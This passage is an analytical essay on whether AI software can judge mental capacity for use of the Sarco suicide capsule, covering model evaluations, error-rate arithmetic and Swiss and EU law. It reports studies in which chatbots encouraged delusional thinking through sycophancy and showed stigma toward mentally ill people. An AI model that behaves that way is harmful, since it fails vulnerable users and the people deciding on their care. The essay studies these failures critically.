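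Sorting requests would be of little use for the Sarco, because everyone who applied would need an assessment. Help with the interview would be more useful. Economou and Kontos (2023), in *Testamentary capacity assessment in dementia using artificial intelligence*, propose similar help for assessing the capacity to make a will. The person would answer "what" questions, about what a will does and what they own, and "why" questions, about who should inherit. Software would check the answers for gaps and contradictions, then advise the expert and explain its advice. For a request to die, such a program might flag that a man wants to be at his daughter's wedding in the spring but is asking to die in the winter, so that the assessor could ask him about it.

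Economou and Kontos have not built the program. To develop it, they would need explanations from people with different degrees of capacity, each with an expert's verdict. Nobody seems to have collected these for requests to die. Their method would also fail for people with a language disorder, because the program could mistake trouble finding words for trouble reasoning. They propose that the software filter out such answers first, so someone who struggles to speak after a stroke would still need a human assessor.

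Using AI as an assistant also requires a rule for cases where its assessment differs from the psychiatrist's. If the psychiatrist can always overrule the program, even a very accurate one may do little good, but otherwise the program controls access. MacIntyre and colleagues describe this dilemma and ask for guidelines on it, but do not say what the rule should be.

### The closest tests so far

The closest thing to a test of whether AI can assess capacity is a Turkish study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026). It used the files of 234 adults whom courts had sent to a hospital for an assessment of their legal capacity. A board of a forensic specialist, a psychiatrist and a neurologist had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, guardianship on narrower grounds, a legal adviser,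 or no measure. The researchers wrote a standard summary of each file, leaving out the board's conclusion, and gave it to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with the text of the law.

The models chose the same option as the board in 80 to 86 per cent of cases, with a kappa between 0.60 and 0.73. That is a respectable result, though always recommending full guardianship would have matched the board in 66 per cent of cases. The models did best when the answer was clear, agreeing with the board on at least 91 per cent of the people it thought needed no guardianship and at least 93 per cent of those it thought needed full guardianship.

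The models did badly on intermediate cases. Turkish law lets people request a form of guardianship for themselves because of old age, disability or serious illness. The board recommended it for 27 people, but the models got only 22 to 30 per cent of them right, usually choosing full guardianship instead. This was partly because the summaries did not say whether the person had asked for guardianship, which is legally decisive. But Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. A program that did the same would wrongly refuse the Sarco to people who are ill but able to decide.

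The models also did not have to do the hardest part of the work, because the summaries already included findings from doctors' examinations, such as impaired insight and judgement. An avatar would have to discover these things in conversation.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real interview. An actor improvised three psychiatric interviews, playing a patient with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia. Ten models and 108 clinicians, mostly trainees, judged whether each of 100 symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess. The reference answers came from three senior psychiatrists, who had spent about three hours on each interview. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right on 72 per cent of the symptoms, and the average clinician on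 68 per cent. Individual clinicians scored between 36 and 89 per cent.

The models were at a disadvantage because they had only a transcript, while the clinicians watched video. But the researchers picked the best of many combinations of model and settings after seeing all the results, which they admit inflates the models' score. Three interviews are also far too few for general conclusions, and listing a patient's symptoms is not the same as judging capacity.

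When an interview did not show whether a symptom was present, clinicians tended to rate it anyway, whereas GPT-5.1 tended to mark symptoms as impossible to assess even when the experts thought they were clearly absent. GPT-5.1 was weakest on nine symptoms that an assessor has to see, such as restlessness or a lack of facial expression, and in the schizophrenia interview it got none of them right. For a decision about death, a program that can return no judgement is better than one that always gives an answer, provided that the developers let it refer the case to a person. However, Exit International has described only two results, a pass and a fail.

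Lenz and colleagues also produced some of the best evidence for AI as an assistant. They paired the clinicians at random and looked at the symptoms on which each pair disagreed, about a third of the total. Picking one of the two answers at random was right 41 to 46 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.1 decided instead, it was right 69 per cent of the time for depression, 71 per cent for mania and 52 per cent for schizophrenia. A fully qualified colleague did slightly worse than the model on depression and mania, and better on schizophrenia. But this was a simulation using ratings already collected, so no clinician had to decide whether to trust the model.

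Clinicians might trust the AI too much. Aydogan and colleagues had two specialists review 60 cases, first without AI and later with a model's recommendation. The specialists revised their initial answer in 13 per cent of the unaided reviews and 7 per cent of the assisted ones. The researchers tentatively interpret this as a sign of more consistent decisions, but it could equally mean that the specialists thought less once they had seen the model's answer, a habit known as automation bias.

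One study did use cases of assisted dying. In *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports*, Spitale, Schneider and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 all 72 English-language case reports from the Dutch committees that review euthanasia after the patient's death, and asked whether the committee had thought the euthanasia justified. GPT-4 was right every time, but the committees wrote the reports after reaching their verdicts and argued for them in the text, so it only had to recognise a conclusion. Answering yes every time would have been right in 78 per cent of cases. Spitale and colleagues say they were not trying to build a system that could replace a committee.

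Assessing capacity involves judging how much ability a person has, then deciding whether it is enough. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared two similar judgements, how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders function and whether they should be eligible for support. It found no significant link between the two among 35 physicians and psychologists, or among seven language models, but the groups were small, so the study could have missed a real link. The models also rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the clinicians did, but these ratings were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. An avatar that sounds modest about its judgement may therefore be no more reliable than one that doesn't.

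Other researchers have tested models on related problems, including psychosis risk (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*) and suicide, partner violence and substance misuse (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*). Models improve quickly, and newer ones may do better than those in any of these studies, but somebody would still have to test them on capacity.

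### Suicide risk is a different question

Research on suicide risk concerns people who may want to die, but it is not direct evidence of whether AI can assess mental capacity. Some of its results are encouraging. McBain et al. (2025) asked three chatbots to rate how appropriate different replies to a suicidal person would be, and compared their ratings with those of expert suicidologists. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that the study used 24 hypothetical scenarios and that the scores (lower is better) were 36.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45.7 for ChatGPT-4o and 54.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude did better than trained mental health professionals, ChatGPT about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated the replies more favourably than the experts had.

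McBain also led a study of how chatbots respond when users ask about suicide. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that they were less consistent on questions of intermediate risk than on the most dangerous ones. None of the three chatbots directly answered any question in the highest risk category, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*. Below that category, however, they were about as likely to answer a high-risk question as a low-risk one.

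Neither study asked a chatbot to judge whether a person had mental capacity. Almost everyone who applied to use the Sarco would count as a high suicide risk, including those with capacity. Even a perfect test of suicide risk would therefore not distinguish Ruth, who has capacity, from the man who believes he deserves his pain.

Suicide risk is also much easier to check than capacity, because no later event reveals whether someone had capacity at a given time. *Machine learning models boost clinicians' ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study of 89,957 patients in the Boston area. The researchers checked clinicians' risk ratings against hospital records of suicide attempts over the next 90 and 180 days.

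The two tasks may even conflict. If Exit International built its avatar on a commercial chatbot, the avatar would have to discuss a person's wish to die at length and sometimes approve it, but the chatbot's makers want it to direct such people to help. The makers also have legal reasons for caution. Farrant notes that in 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had failed to intervene when he discussed self-harm.

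### Where a conversation could go wrong

A conversation lets the assessor follow up on answers, but it creates problems that a questionnaire does not have. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) used 5,188 test items to assess models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found substantial gaps in their consistency and safety. The gaps were especially large in tasks with several rounds of follow-up, which would make up most of an avatar's interview.

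AI models tend to agree with the user, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4o could act as therapists and found that they, including larger and newer ones, encouraged delusional thinking, probably because of sycophancy. A sycophantic program might accept the man's belief that he deserves his pain and then judge his reasoning to be consistent.

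The same models showed stigma towards people with mental health conditions, which could lead an AI assessor to refuse someone for mentioning schizophrenia. The two faults would not cancel out, because they would affect different people. A therapist is supposed to be supportive, though, and developers could instruct an assessor to be more sceptical. To check whether this worked, they could give the program the same case with and without the user pushing for a pass, and compare the verdicts.

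Models can also give different answers to the same question. When Aydogan and colleagues repeated their test a month later, the models gave the same answer in 94 to 97 per cent of cases. That is good by the standards of human assessors, but between 7 and 14 of the 234 people would have had a different result from the same file. Live conversations would probably vary more, because the questions and answers would change slightly each time.

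Small changes to a program's instructions can matter more than repetition. Spitale and colleagues first asked GPT-4 whether "everyone" agreed that euthanasia was justified, and it answered no in every contested case. It reached its perfect score only after they asked about the committee instead. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 84 per cent of symptoms in the depression interview, but only 68 per cent when its instructions included the official definitions of the symptoms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87 per cent both ways. Developers would therefore have to test whether giving an avatar a careful definition of the four abilities improved its judgement, and test it again whenever they changed the model.

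There is very little evidence on whether AI would treat different groups equally. Aydogan and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women or between people over and under 65, but they had too few cases to rule out smaller differences. They did not report results by ethnicity or native language. MacIntyre and colleagues cite a study in which AI identified patients' race from cropped or degraded medical images, often when experts could not. Removing a sensitive fact from a person's file may therefore not stop a program from using it.

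Nitschke told Farrant that he did not know whether his software had biases, and added, "We can do what we can to eliminate that." A practical first step would be to have people with different accents, disabilities and levels of education give answers with the same content, and compare the software's verdicts. Differences in speech are especially important to test, because illnesses that lead people to ask for help to die can also make their speech slow or hard to understand.

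A program may also be unable to tell a sincere answer from a prepared one. *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* found that an early version of ChatGPT could help a user feign a psychotic illness. A person hoping to use the Sarco would instead want to seem well. Psychiatrists can be fooled too, but they can check what a person tells them against medical records.

However, someone who has thought about dying for ten years and someone who has rehearsed to hide a delusion will both have fluent answers, so preparation is not a sign of dishonesty. A program that penalised fluency would refuse some of the people who had thought hardest about their decision. Preparation also complicates the case for publishing the criteria, because answers from applicants who knew the criteria would be weaker evidence of what they really believe.

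### Dual testing and what it can show

In *The Sarco suicide pod*, Bateman quotes Nitschke as hoping to run "dual testing", in which medical services and the software would assess the same people "so that the efficacy of the AI program can be established".

Having both the program and a psychiatrist assess each person is a sensible way to start. It would quickly reveal a program that was badly wrong, and everyone would still see a psychiatrist while the arrangement lasted. Each assessor would have to reach a verdict without knowing the other's, because automation bias alone could otherwise lead the psychiatrist to agree with the program.

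The trouble is that dual testing cannot show what Nitschke most wants to show. If the psychiatrist's verdict is the reference standard, every disagreement counts as an error by the software. Suppose that psychiatrists are right about 85 per cent of people, the software is right about 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. They would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815

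The better assessor would appear to be 81.5 per cent accurate, while a program that copied all the psychiatrists' mistakes would score 100 per cent.

If the software agreed with psychiatrists as often as they agreed with each other, Nitschke could make the weaker claim that using it was no worse than adding another psychiatrist, and cheaper. But this would not support his argument for replacing psychiatrists because their judgement is unreliable, since he would have shown only that his program was about as unreliable as they are.

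To show that software is better, researchers would need a more trustworthy standard than one psychiatrist's opinion, most obviously an expert panel. Several assessors could watch a recorded interview, reach separate verdicts and then discuss them, as the three senior psychiatrists did for Lenz and colleagues. The panel could include a psychologist and a social worker, and it could have information beyond a single interview, such as a second conversation a fortnight later. Researchers could then compare both the software and an ordinary psychiatrist with the panel, and either could agree with it more often.

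The researchers should also publish how often the panel members disagreed before their discussion. Lenz and colleagues' panel discussed cases until everyone agreed, which makes scoring simple but hides which cases were difficult. If five experts split three to two about a man's capacity, it would be odd to mark a program wrong for giving the minority's answer. The scoring could instead give credit for referring such a case to a person.

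The people in the trial do not have to be applicants to use the Sarco. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with four experts on 100 real conversations from a crisis text line for young people. Similarly, people already seeking an assisted suicide through a Swiss organisation could agree to an extra interview with the software, and their doctors would never see its assessment. Researchers could also have actors play people who lack one particular ability, so that the right answer is known from the start.

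None of this would remove the panel's own values from its verdicts, so the researchers should also publish the threshold it used.

### An example with 371 applicants

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the error rates. In 2024, Meaker reported 371 applicants; the other figures here are invented. Suppose that 10 per cent of the applicants, about 37 people, lack capacity and the other 334 have it. Suppose also that the software wrongly passes 10 per cent of those who lack capacity and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of those who have it.

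It would then wrongly pass about 4 people and wrongly refuse about 33. Its verdict would be right for 90 per cent of the applicants, but a program that passed everybody would be right just as often. Exit International would therefore need to report the two error rates separately, not just a single figure for accuracy.

The rules for retesting and for combining assessments can matter as much as the test's accuracy. If people could try up to three times and the attempts were independent, the chance of a wrongful pass would rise from 10 per cent to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Retesting would also allow nearly everyone who had been wrongly refused to pass. Requiring a pass from both the software and a psychiatrist would reduce wrongful passes but increase wrongful refusals. The table assumes that the psychiatrist has the same error rates as the software and that their errors are independent.

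| Rule | Wrongly passed, out of 37 | Wrongly refused, out of 334 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | about 4 | about 33 |
| Up to three attempts | about 10 | fewer than 1 |
| One attempt each with the software and a psychiatrist, both must pass | fewer than 1 | about 63 |

Real errors would not be independent, so retesting and a second assessor would change the numbers less than the table suggests. Someone whose calm, articulate manner hides a delusion might deceive both the software and the psychiatrist. Still, the table shows why using AI beside a clinician is not necessarily a compromise. Requiring both to agree is the strictest of the three rules, while letting either approve a person would be more lenient than a single test.

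A trial of this size could not show that the software was safe, even if it went perfectly. Suppose the software correctly refused all 37 people who lacked capacity. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, one looks for the rate *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁷ = 0.05

Even if the trial produced no wrongful passes, the software might still pass up to about 8 per cent of people who lack capacity. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require testing about 300 people without capacity and making no mistakes. If only a tenth of applicants lacked capacity, finding those 300 would take about 3,000 applicants, eight times as many as were applying in 2024.

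### Four wrongful passes against 33 wrongful refusals

Which kind of error does more harm depends on how bad each one is as well as how often it happens. The example has nine wrongful refusals for every wrongful pass, so the refusals do more harm in total unless a wrongful pass is at least nine times as bad. Many people would say it is, because someone who dies after a wrongful pass can't appeal or recover from the illness that clouded their judgement. Some of the four people wrongly passed might never press the button, but no one can count on that when assessing capacity.

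Defenders of the right to die can accept all of this and still insist that wrongful refusals do serious harm. If the person's condition is getting worse, a correction can come too late. A woman with a brain tumour may have capacity in March, be wrongly assessed as lacking it, and have lost it by the time anyone corrects the error in June. Someone with a nerve disease may still be able to decide by then but be too weak to carry out the final act.

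Even those who can be assessed again must wait, which may mean weeks of suffering they had decided not to endure. They have also been told, wrongly, that they are unable to make the most important decision of their lives. If relatives or doctors learn of the verdict, they may start to doubt the person's other decisions.

Whether a wrong refusal can be reversed also depends on what happens afterwards. Most of the 33 could have the mistake corrected in days if somebody independent promptly reassessed them. Otherwise, they could only retake the test that produced the mistake.

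## Who answers for the decision in law

If the software wrongly assessed someone as having mental capacity and that person then died, relatives or a prosecutor would have to work out whom to hold responsible. No Swiss court appears to have decided that question for software. The closest guidance comes from a legal opinion about the capsule, an unfinished criminal case about its only use, and several laws written for other purposes.

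### The 2021 legal review

Exit International commissioned the review of the capsule from Daniel Hürlimann, a Swiss legal scholar, who concluded that helping a competent person to use it was not an offence. Some news outlets misreported this as official approval. India Today NE's *Switzerland approves euthanasia device* wrongly reported that Switzerland had legalised the capsule. Proto.life's claim about a medical review board was also wrong. An opinion written for a client does not bind prosecutors or courts, and in 2024 the Swiss authorities took a different view.

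Hürlimann concludes that people may help a competent person die. That conclusion can be correct without settling who may establish the person's competence, or whether a program can. Competence is also harder to verify than age, which an identity card can show.

Swiss criminal law doesn't settle who answers for the decision. Article 115 of the criminal code doesn't specify who must assess mental capacity. It doesn't forbid Exit International from using software instead of a human assessor, but it gives the software's verdict no legal force. A pass would be evidence that the helpers believed the person had capacity, but a court could still find that the person lacked it.

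### The death in Schaffhausen and the criminal case

The authorities objected to the capsule before anyone had used it. In July 2024, after The Last Resort announced that the first use was near, the cantonal doctor of Valais issued a precautionary ban. According to The Swiss Times' *Criminal proceedings after use of Sarco suicide capsule in Schaffhausen* (2024), prosecutors in several cantons, including Schaffhausen, said that summer that they would open criminal proceedings if anyone used the capsule on their territory.

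A 64-year-old woman died in the Sarco capsule in Switzerland on 23 September 2024. A lawyer informed the prosecutors, as Bluewin's *Court orders pre-trial detention after Sarco operation* reported, and the police arrested several people. On the same day Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, the Swiss health minister, told parliament that the capsule did not comply with the law. She said that it did not meet product safety requirements, so nobody could lawfully put it on the market, and that its use was incompatible with the purpose of the Chemicals Act. Neither ground concerned the occupant's capacity, so a better capacity test would not have resolved her objections. Her statement was the government's reading of the law, which a court could reject.

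Within three days the police had released everyone except one person. Prosecutors were seeking pre-trial detention for that person, according to Bluewin's *Detention requested for one person after Sarco deployment in Schaffhausen* (2024). He was Florian Willet, co-president of The Last Resort, and he spent 70 days in custody. Prosecutors at first suspected him of intentional homicide. Zrinski's *Bundesgericht* (2026) explains that they suspected he had killed the woman himself, which had nothing to do with her capacity. When they released him in December, they said they no longer suspected homicide but that there was "still a strong suspicion" of incitement and assistance to suicide, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2024). They added that the presumption of innocence applied.

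Some later reports said the case had ended without charges, while others described it as undecided. It was still open in June 2026, the latest date for which there is a clear report. The confusion may have arisen because prosecutors dropped the homicide suspicion and the case against Willet closed after he died in Germany in May 2025. Proceedings against other people continue. According to *Fall Sarco*, a report by the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, the authorities suspect that the organisation helped the woman for selfish motives, which would make the assistance a crime under Article 115.

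Two sets of rulings by the Federal Supreme Court show how far such an investigation can reach. In March 2026 the court let prosecutors search the devices of a Dutch journalist police had found on a path near the capsule. She argued that she was there as a reporter and had to protect her sources, but the court ruled that, as a suspect in the case, she could not rely on source protection.

In May the Supreme Court reached a similar decision about a lawyer who had advised The Last Resort and a trainee at his firm. A cantonal court had refused access to their laptops and phones because it saw no sign that they had taken part in the death. The Supreme Court disagreed. The lawyer had reported the death promptly and from the area itself, which suggested to the judges that he had done more that day than give advice. Swissinfo's *Sarco-Kapsel* (2026) adds that neither the firm nor The Last Resort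 can use legal privilege to withhold the material, although the cantonal court must first remove anything unrelated to the death. Grounds for a search are far from enough for a conviction, but the decision suggests that people who attend a death approved by software could face questions along with the software's makers.

Because the woman had seen a psychiatrist, even a final judgment in this case may not address software. A second investigation, which became known in January 2026, is closer to the question of capacity. Prosecutors in Cologne were examining Willet's own death, including whether he had capacity when he died. *Staatsanwaltschaft darf Dokumente von Anwalt zu Sarco-Kapsel sichten* (Fehlmann, 2026), an agency report carried by the Swiss news site Watson, links to coverage of it. The investigation names individuals, but being named does not prove they did anything wrong. The investigation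 shows that a person's capacity can still be in dispute months after their death, when nobody can assess them again.

### A wrongful pass in criminal law

In February 2026 Watson's *Ausländische Organisation testet Suizidhalsband in der Schweiz* reported that Nitschke planned to present an AI capacity test called Nora in Zurich the following month, as part of another project. The article questioned whether AI could assess capacity and said that the algorithm bears no responsibility for the outcome. This is right, since nobody can fine or imprison a program. Responsibility must fall on people or organisations, or else nobody will be responsible, as van Kolfschooten fears.

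Suppose the avatar finds that the man who believes he deserves his pain has capacity, and he dies in the capsule. A Swiss court would first have to decide whether he actually did have capacity. If he didn't, the court would consider the homicide offences rather than assisted suicide.

The helpers would probably say that they believed the software. Under criminal law, a Swiss court judges people who are mistaken about the facts according to what they believed, so an honest belief that the man had capacity would count against a conviction for intentional homicide. But if they could have avoided the mistake by taking proper care, the court could convict them of negligent homicide, which carries up to three years in prison. The case would then depend on whether it was reasonable to trust the software.

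Anyone present would be the easiest person to investigate, because they could describe what they saw. If the man talked about his punishment while getting into the capsule, a companion who went ahead anyway could hardly use the AI's pass as a defence. A court might find that the companion knew he might lack capacity and accepted that risk, which is enough for intent in Swiss law. If he seemed calm and lucid, the companion would have a much better defence. What the companion did would matter too, since being in the room does not by itself count as helping.

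*The organisation supplying access* would have more to explain, because it chose software when a doctor usually assesses the person. That choice would not automatically be careless, but the organisation would need evidence that the software was reliable, and a prosecutor could quote Nitschke's public statement that nobody has independently validated it.

The operator, which runs the software from day to day, may be the developer or a separate organisation. Its decisions include the pass threshold, the number of attempts allowed and when to update the software. Suppose the operator installed a new model on Monday without retesting, and the man took the test on Tuesday. If the old model would have detected his delusion, the operator's carelessness is a more obvious cause of the wrongful pass than anything the original developers did.

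*The developer* is the hardest to prosecute. A prosecutor would have to show that the developers could have foreseen this kind of error, that they failed to take reasonable care, and that a careful developer would have prevented the death. The first may be fairly easy to prove, because researchers have already described how chatbots go along with delusional beliefs, but the last could be very hard, since good software also makes mistakes. If Exit International had built the avatar on another company's model, that company could also argue that it never intended anyone to use the model this way. Working from abroad would not by itself protect the developers, because Swiss criminal law also covers offences that take effect in Switzerland. However, investigators would need help from other countries to get the evidence.

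Several people may each make a small mistake without any one of them being careless enough to be convicted. Article 102 of the Swiss criminal code partly addresses such cases. If poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute an offence to a particular person, a court can attribute it to the organisation and fine it up to 5 million francs. The article covers offences committed in the course of commercial activities, so it is uncertain whether it would apply to a non-profit group that gives its test away.

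Even if the program correctly passes someone, liability under Article 115 also depends on whether the helper's motives were selfish. The relevant motives would be those of the people who supply the program, since the program has none. Charging a fee for every pass would look worse than offering the test free, because the supplier would earn more by passing more people. It is unclear whether a court would also treat seeking publicity for a campaign as selfish.

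Prosecutors do not automatically accept a death because an assisted-suicide organisation has reported it. In a case before the Kantonsgericht Basel-Landschaft (*Verfahrenseinstellung*, 2025), a companion reported an assisted death to the police in January 2025. Prosecutors closed their investigation in April, and someone appealed against the closure. The offences listed in the case included intentional and negligent homicide.

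### Compensation

Relatives could also sue, and a civil court would not need proof of a crime. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, a person who unlawfully and carelessly causes harm must pay for it. After a death, the claim can cover funeral costs, dependants' lost support, and a sum for their suffering. An employer is generally liable for harm its employees cause in their work unless it can show that it took proper care.

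The relatives' main difficulty would be proof. Swiss law normally presumes that an adult has capacity, so they would usually have to show that the man lacked it, and then that the software should have detected this. A widow might know that her husband had talked for months about being punished, but she is unlikely to know how the software assessed what he told the avatar.

Product liability law could make a claim easier for the relatives because they would have to prove only that a defective product caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. But the Swiss act was written for physical goods, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers software. A European Union directive expressly includes software and applies to products sold from December 2026, but it does not bind Switzerland. Even under the directive, a court would have to decide what counts as a defect in a capacity test. A single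 wrong verdict can't be enough, because by that standard the questionnaires psychiatrists use would also be defective.

Exit International could ask users to accept that they take the test at their own risk. This waiver would offer limited protection, because Swiss law does not allow a party to exclude liability for gross negligence in advance. A user who lacked the capacity to choose death may also have lacked the capacity to give up legal claims about it, although a court would have to examine the two decisions separately.

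The law puts much less pressure on anyone to avoid wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. Swiss law lets people choose how and when to die but doesn't entitle them to anyone's help, so someone the software wrongly refused would probably have no grounds to sue. An organisation that took its legal risks seriously would therefore set a high threshold and refuse many people who are able to decide. A developer afraid of liability might be even more restrictive than doctors, whom Nitschke accuses of being too restrictive.

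### Whether the software is a medical device

Medical-device law would require evidence before anyone relies on the product, which criminal and civil law can't do. *Assisted Suicide with Sarco capsule in Switzerland* (Pilottin and Hotz, 2025) examines whether this law covers the capsule. Swissmedic, the Swiss agency for medicines and medical devices, said in August 2024 that it does not, because the law's purpose is to protect health and a device for suicide contradicts that purpose. Pilottin and Hotz also describe an internal memo containing the practical concern that if a device for causing death qualified, so would many other objects that can kill.

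Pilottin and Hotz find the agency's position understandable but open to dispute. Palliative care also relieves suffering without curing anyone, and everybody accepts it as medicine. In a 2024 ruling about a healthy person, the Federal Supreme Court held that prescribing a lethal drug for suicide served no therapeutic purpose, which could leave room for a different answer when the person is ill. The Last Resort's own website says the capsule is for people with certain illnesses, such as terminal or age-related ones. On that reading, the two-person capsule might have a medical purpose for Martin, who has heart failure, but not for Ruth.

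Swissmedic's statement about the capsule does not settle whether the capacity software is a medical device. The legal definition expressly includes software, but the software must have a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring a disease, and the manufacturer's own description largely determines that purpose. Because capacity is not a disease, a program that only tested whether a person understood the decision might fall outside the definition, while one advertised as detecting depression or delusions would probably fall within it. Exit International could keep its software out of the medical rules by describing it modestly, but a good capacity test has to look for delusions, and a court might consider what the software actually does.

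If the software did qualify as a medical device, its manufacturer would have to show that it is safe and performs as claimed, because Switzerland follows the EU's medical-device regulation. The regulation puts software in its highest risk class if it informs a diagnostic or treatment decision that could cause death. An independent body would then have to examine the evidence before the product could go on sale. The avatar test has not had this kind of validation. Nor has anyone tested whether a decision to let someone use the capsule is a "diagnostic or treatment" decision.

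Pilottin and Hotz also consider how the government could close the gap. It could add the capsule to a list of non-medical products that must meet medical-device standards, as it has done with some cosmetic products, but Switzerland's list would then differ from the EU's. If the capsule counted as a medical device, the government could require a doctor's prescription, which would bring back the gatekeeper Nitschke wants to remove. Parliament could make suppliers strictly liable for injuries, but Pilottin and Hotz point out that this would not ensure that anyone assessed the user's capacity. People could also still print a capsule at home, in which case it is unclear who the manufacturer is.

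Their most useful suggestion is a federal law covering the whole process of assisted dying, with basic rules on information and capacity. It need not put doctors in charge. It could specify who may assess capacity, and either allow software under stated conditions or exclude it. At the time they wrote, the Federal Council did not want new legislation. Without it, prosecutors are left to set the limits case by case, after someone has died.

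### What the EU's AI Act would add

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to a test that a Swiss organisation offers only in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. The avatar test, however, is supposed to be online. The Act covers organisations that supply an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based, and it can also apply when people in the EU use the system's results. If a Dutch woman took the test at home in Utrecht before travelling to Switzerland, a regulator could reasonably argue that the Act applied.

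The EU AI Act's strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the avatar test may not be one. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and policing. The list includes some decisions about access to public services, but only those made by or on behalf of a public authority. It does not include private screening for assisted suicide. The test could still be high-risk under medical-device law, because the Act as adopted in 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment. It could also be high-risk if the software tried to infer emotions from a person's face or voice, since it could then count as an emotion-recognition system, which is on the list.

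This creates an odd incentive to use a text-only test, which would miss signs such as an expressionless face but would be more likely to escape the stricter rules.

A high-risk system needs documented risk management, suitable data, automatic records and evidence of accuracy. It also needs human oversight by someone who can understand its limits and override its result. If passing the avatar's assessment activated the capsule directly, that would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not apply yet. The Act already bans AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of old or disabled people to distort their behaviour and cause serious harm. This ban could apply if an avatar steered people towards death, but not if it only misjudged their capacity.

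### The record an investigator would need

The disputes over laptops and phones in the Schaffhausen case lasted until 2026, well over a year after the death. They mostly concerned who had taken part. With software as the gatekeeper, investigators would also have to reconstruct how it reached its verdict, and they could do that only if someone had kept the right material:

- a full recording of the conversation, with video if the software used it, and not just a summary that the software wrote;
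- proof that the person who took the test was the person who died, and any evidence of who else was in the room;
- every earlier attempt, including failures and tests that the person broke off;
- the exact version of the model, its instructions and the threshold in force that day;
- the times of the pass and of the death, and a note of anyone who raised a concern in between;
- the results of any validation, so that a court could judge whether it was reasonable to trust the software.

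Most of this is easy to store, and it would be more than the doctors recorded in many of the Dutch psychiatric cases. But a psychiatrist can answer questions afterwards. An investigator could put the man's answers to the avatar again, but the model may give a different verdict, and if its supplier has withdrawn that version, repeating the test may be impossible. Asking a chatbot to explain an old decision is also a poor substitute, because it may produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the verdict.

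Exit International should not hold the only copy of the recording, since it would be a possible suspect. An independent body could keep a sealed copy and release it to a prosecutor or, under strict conditions, to relatives. A woman might tell the avatar things about her marriage that she had never told her husband, so she should know before she starts who could later hear them. Knowing this might make her less frank, which would make the test less accurate. If a user refused to be recorded, her helpers would have very little evidence that they had reason to believe she had the capacity to decide.
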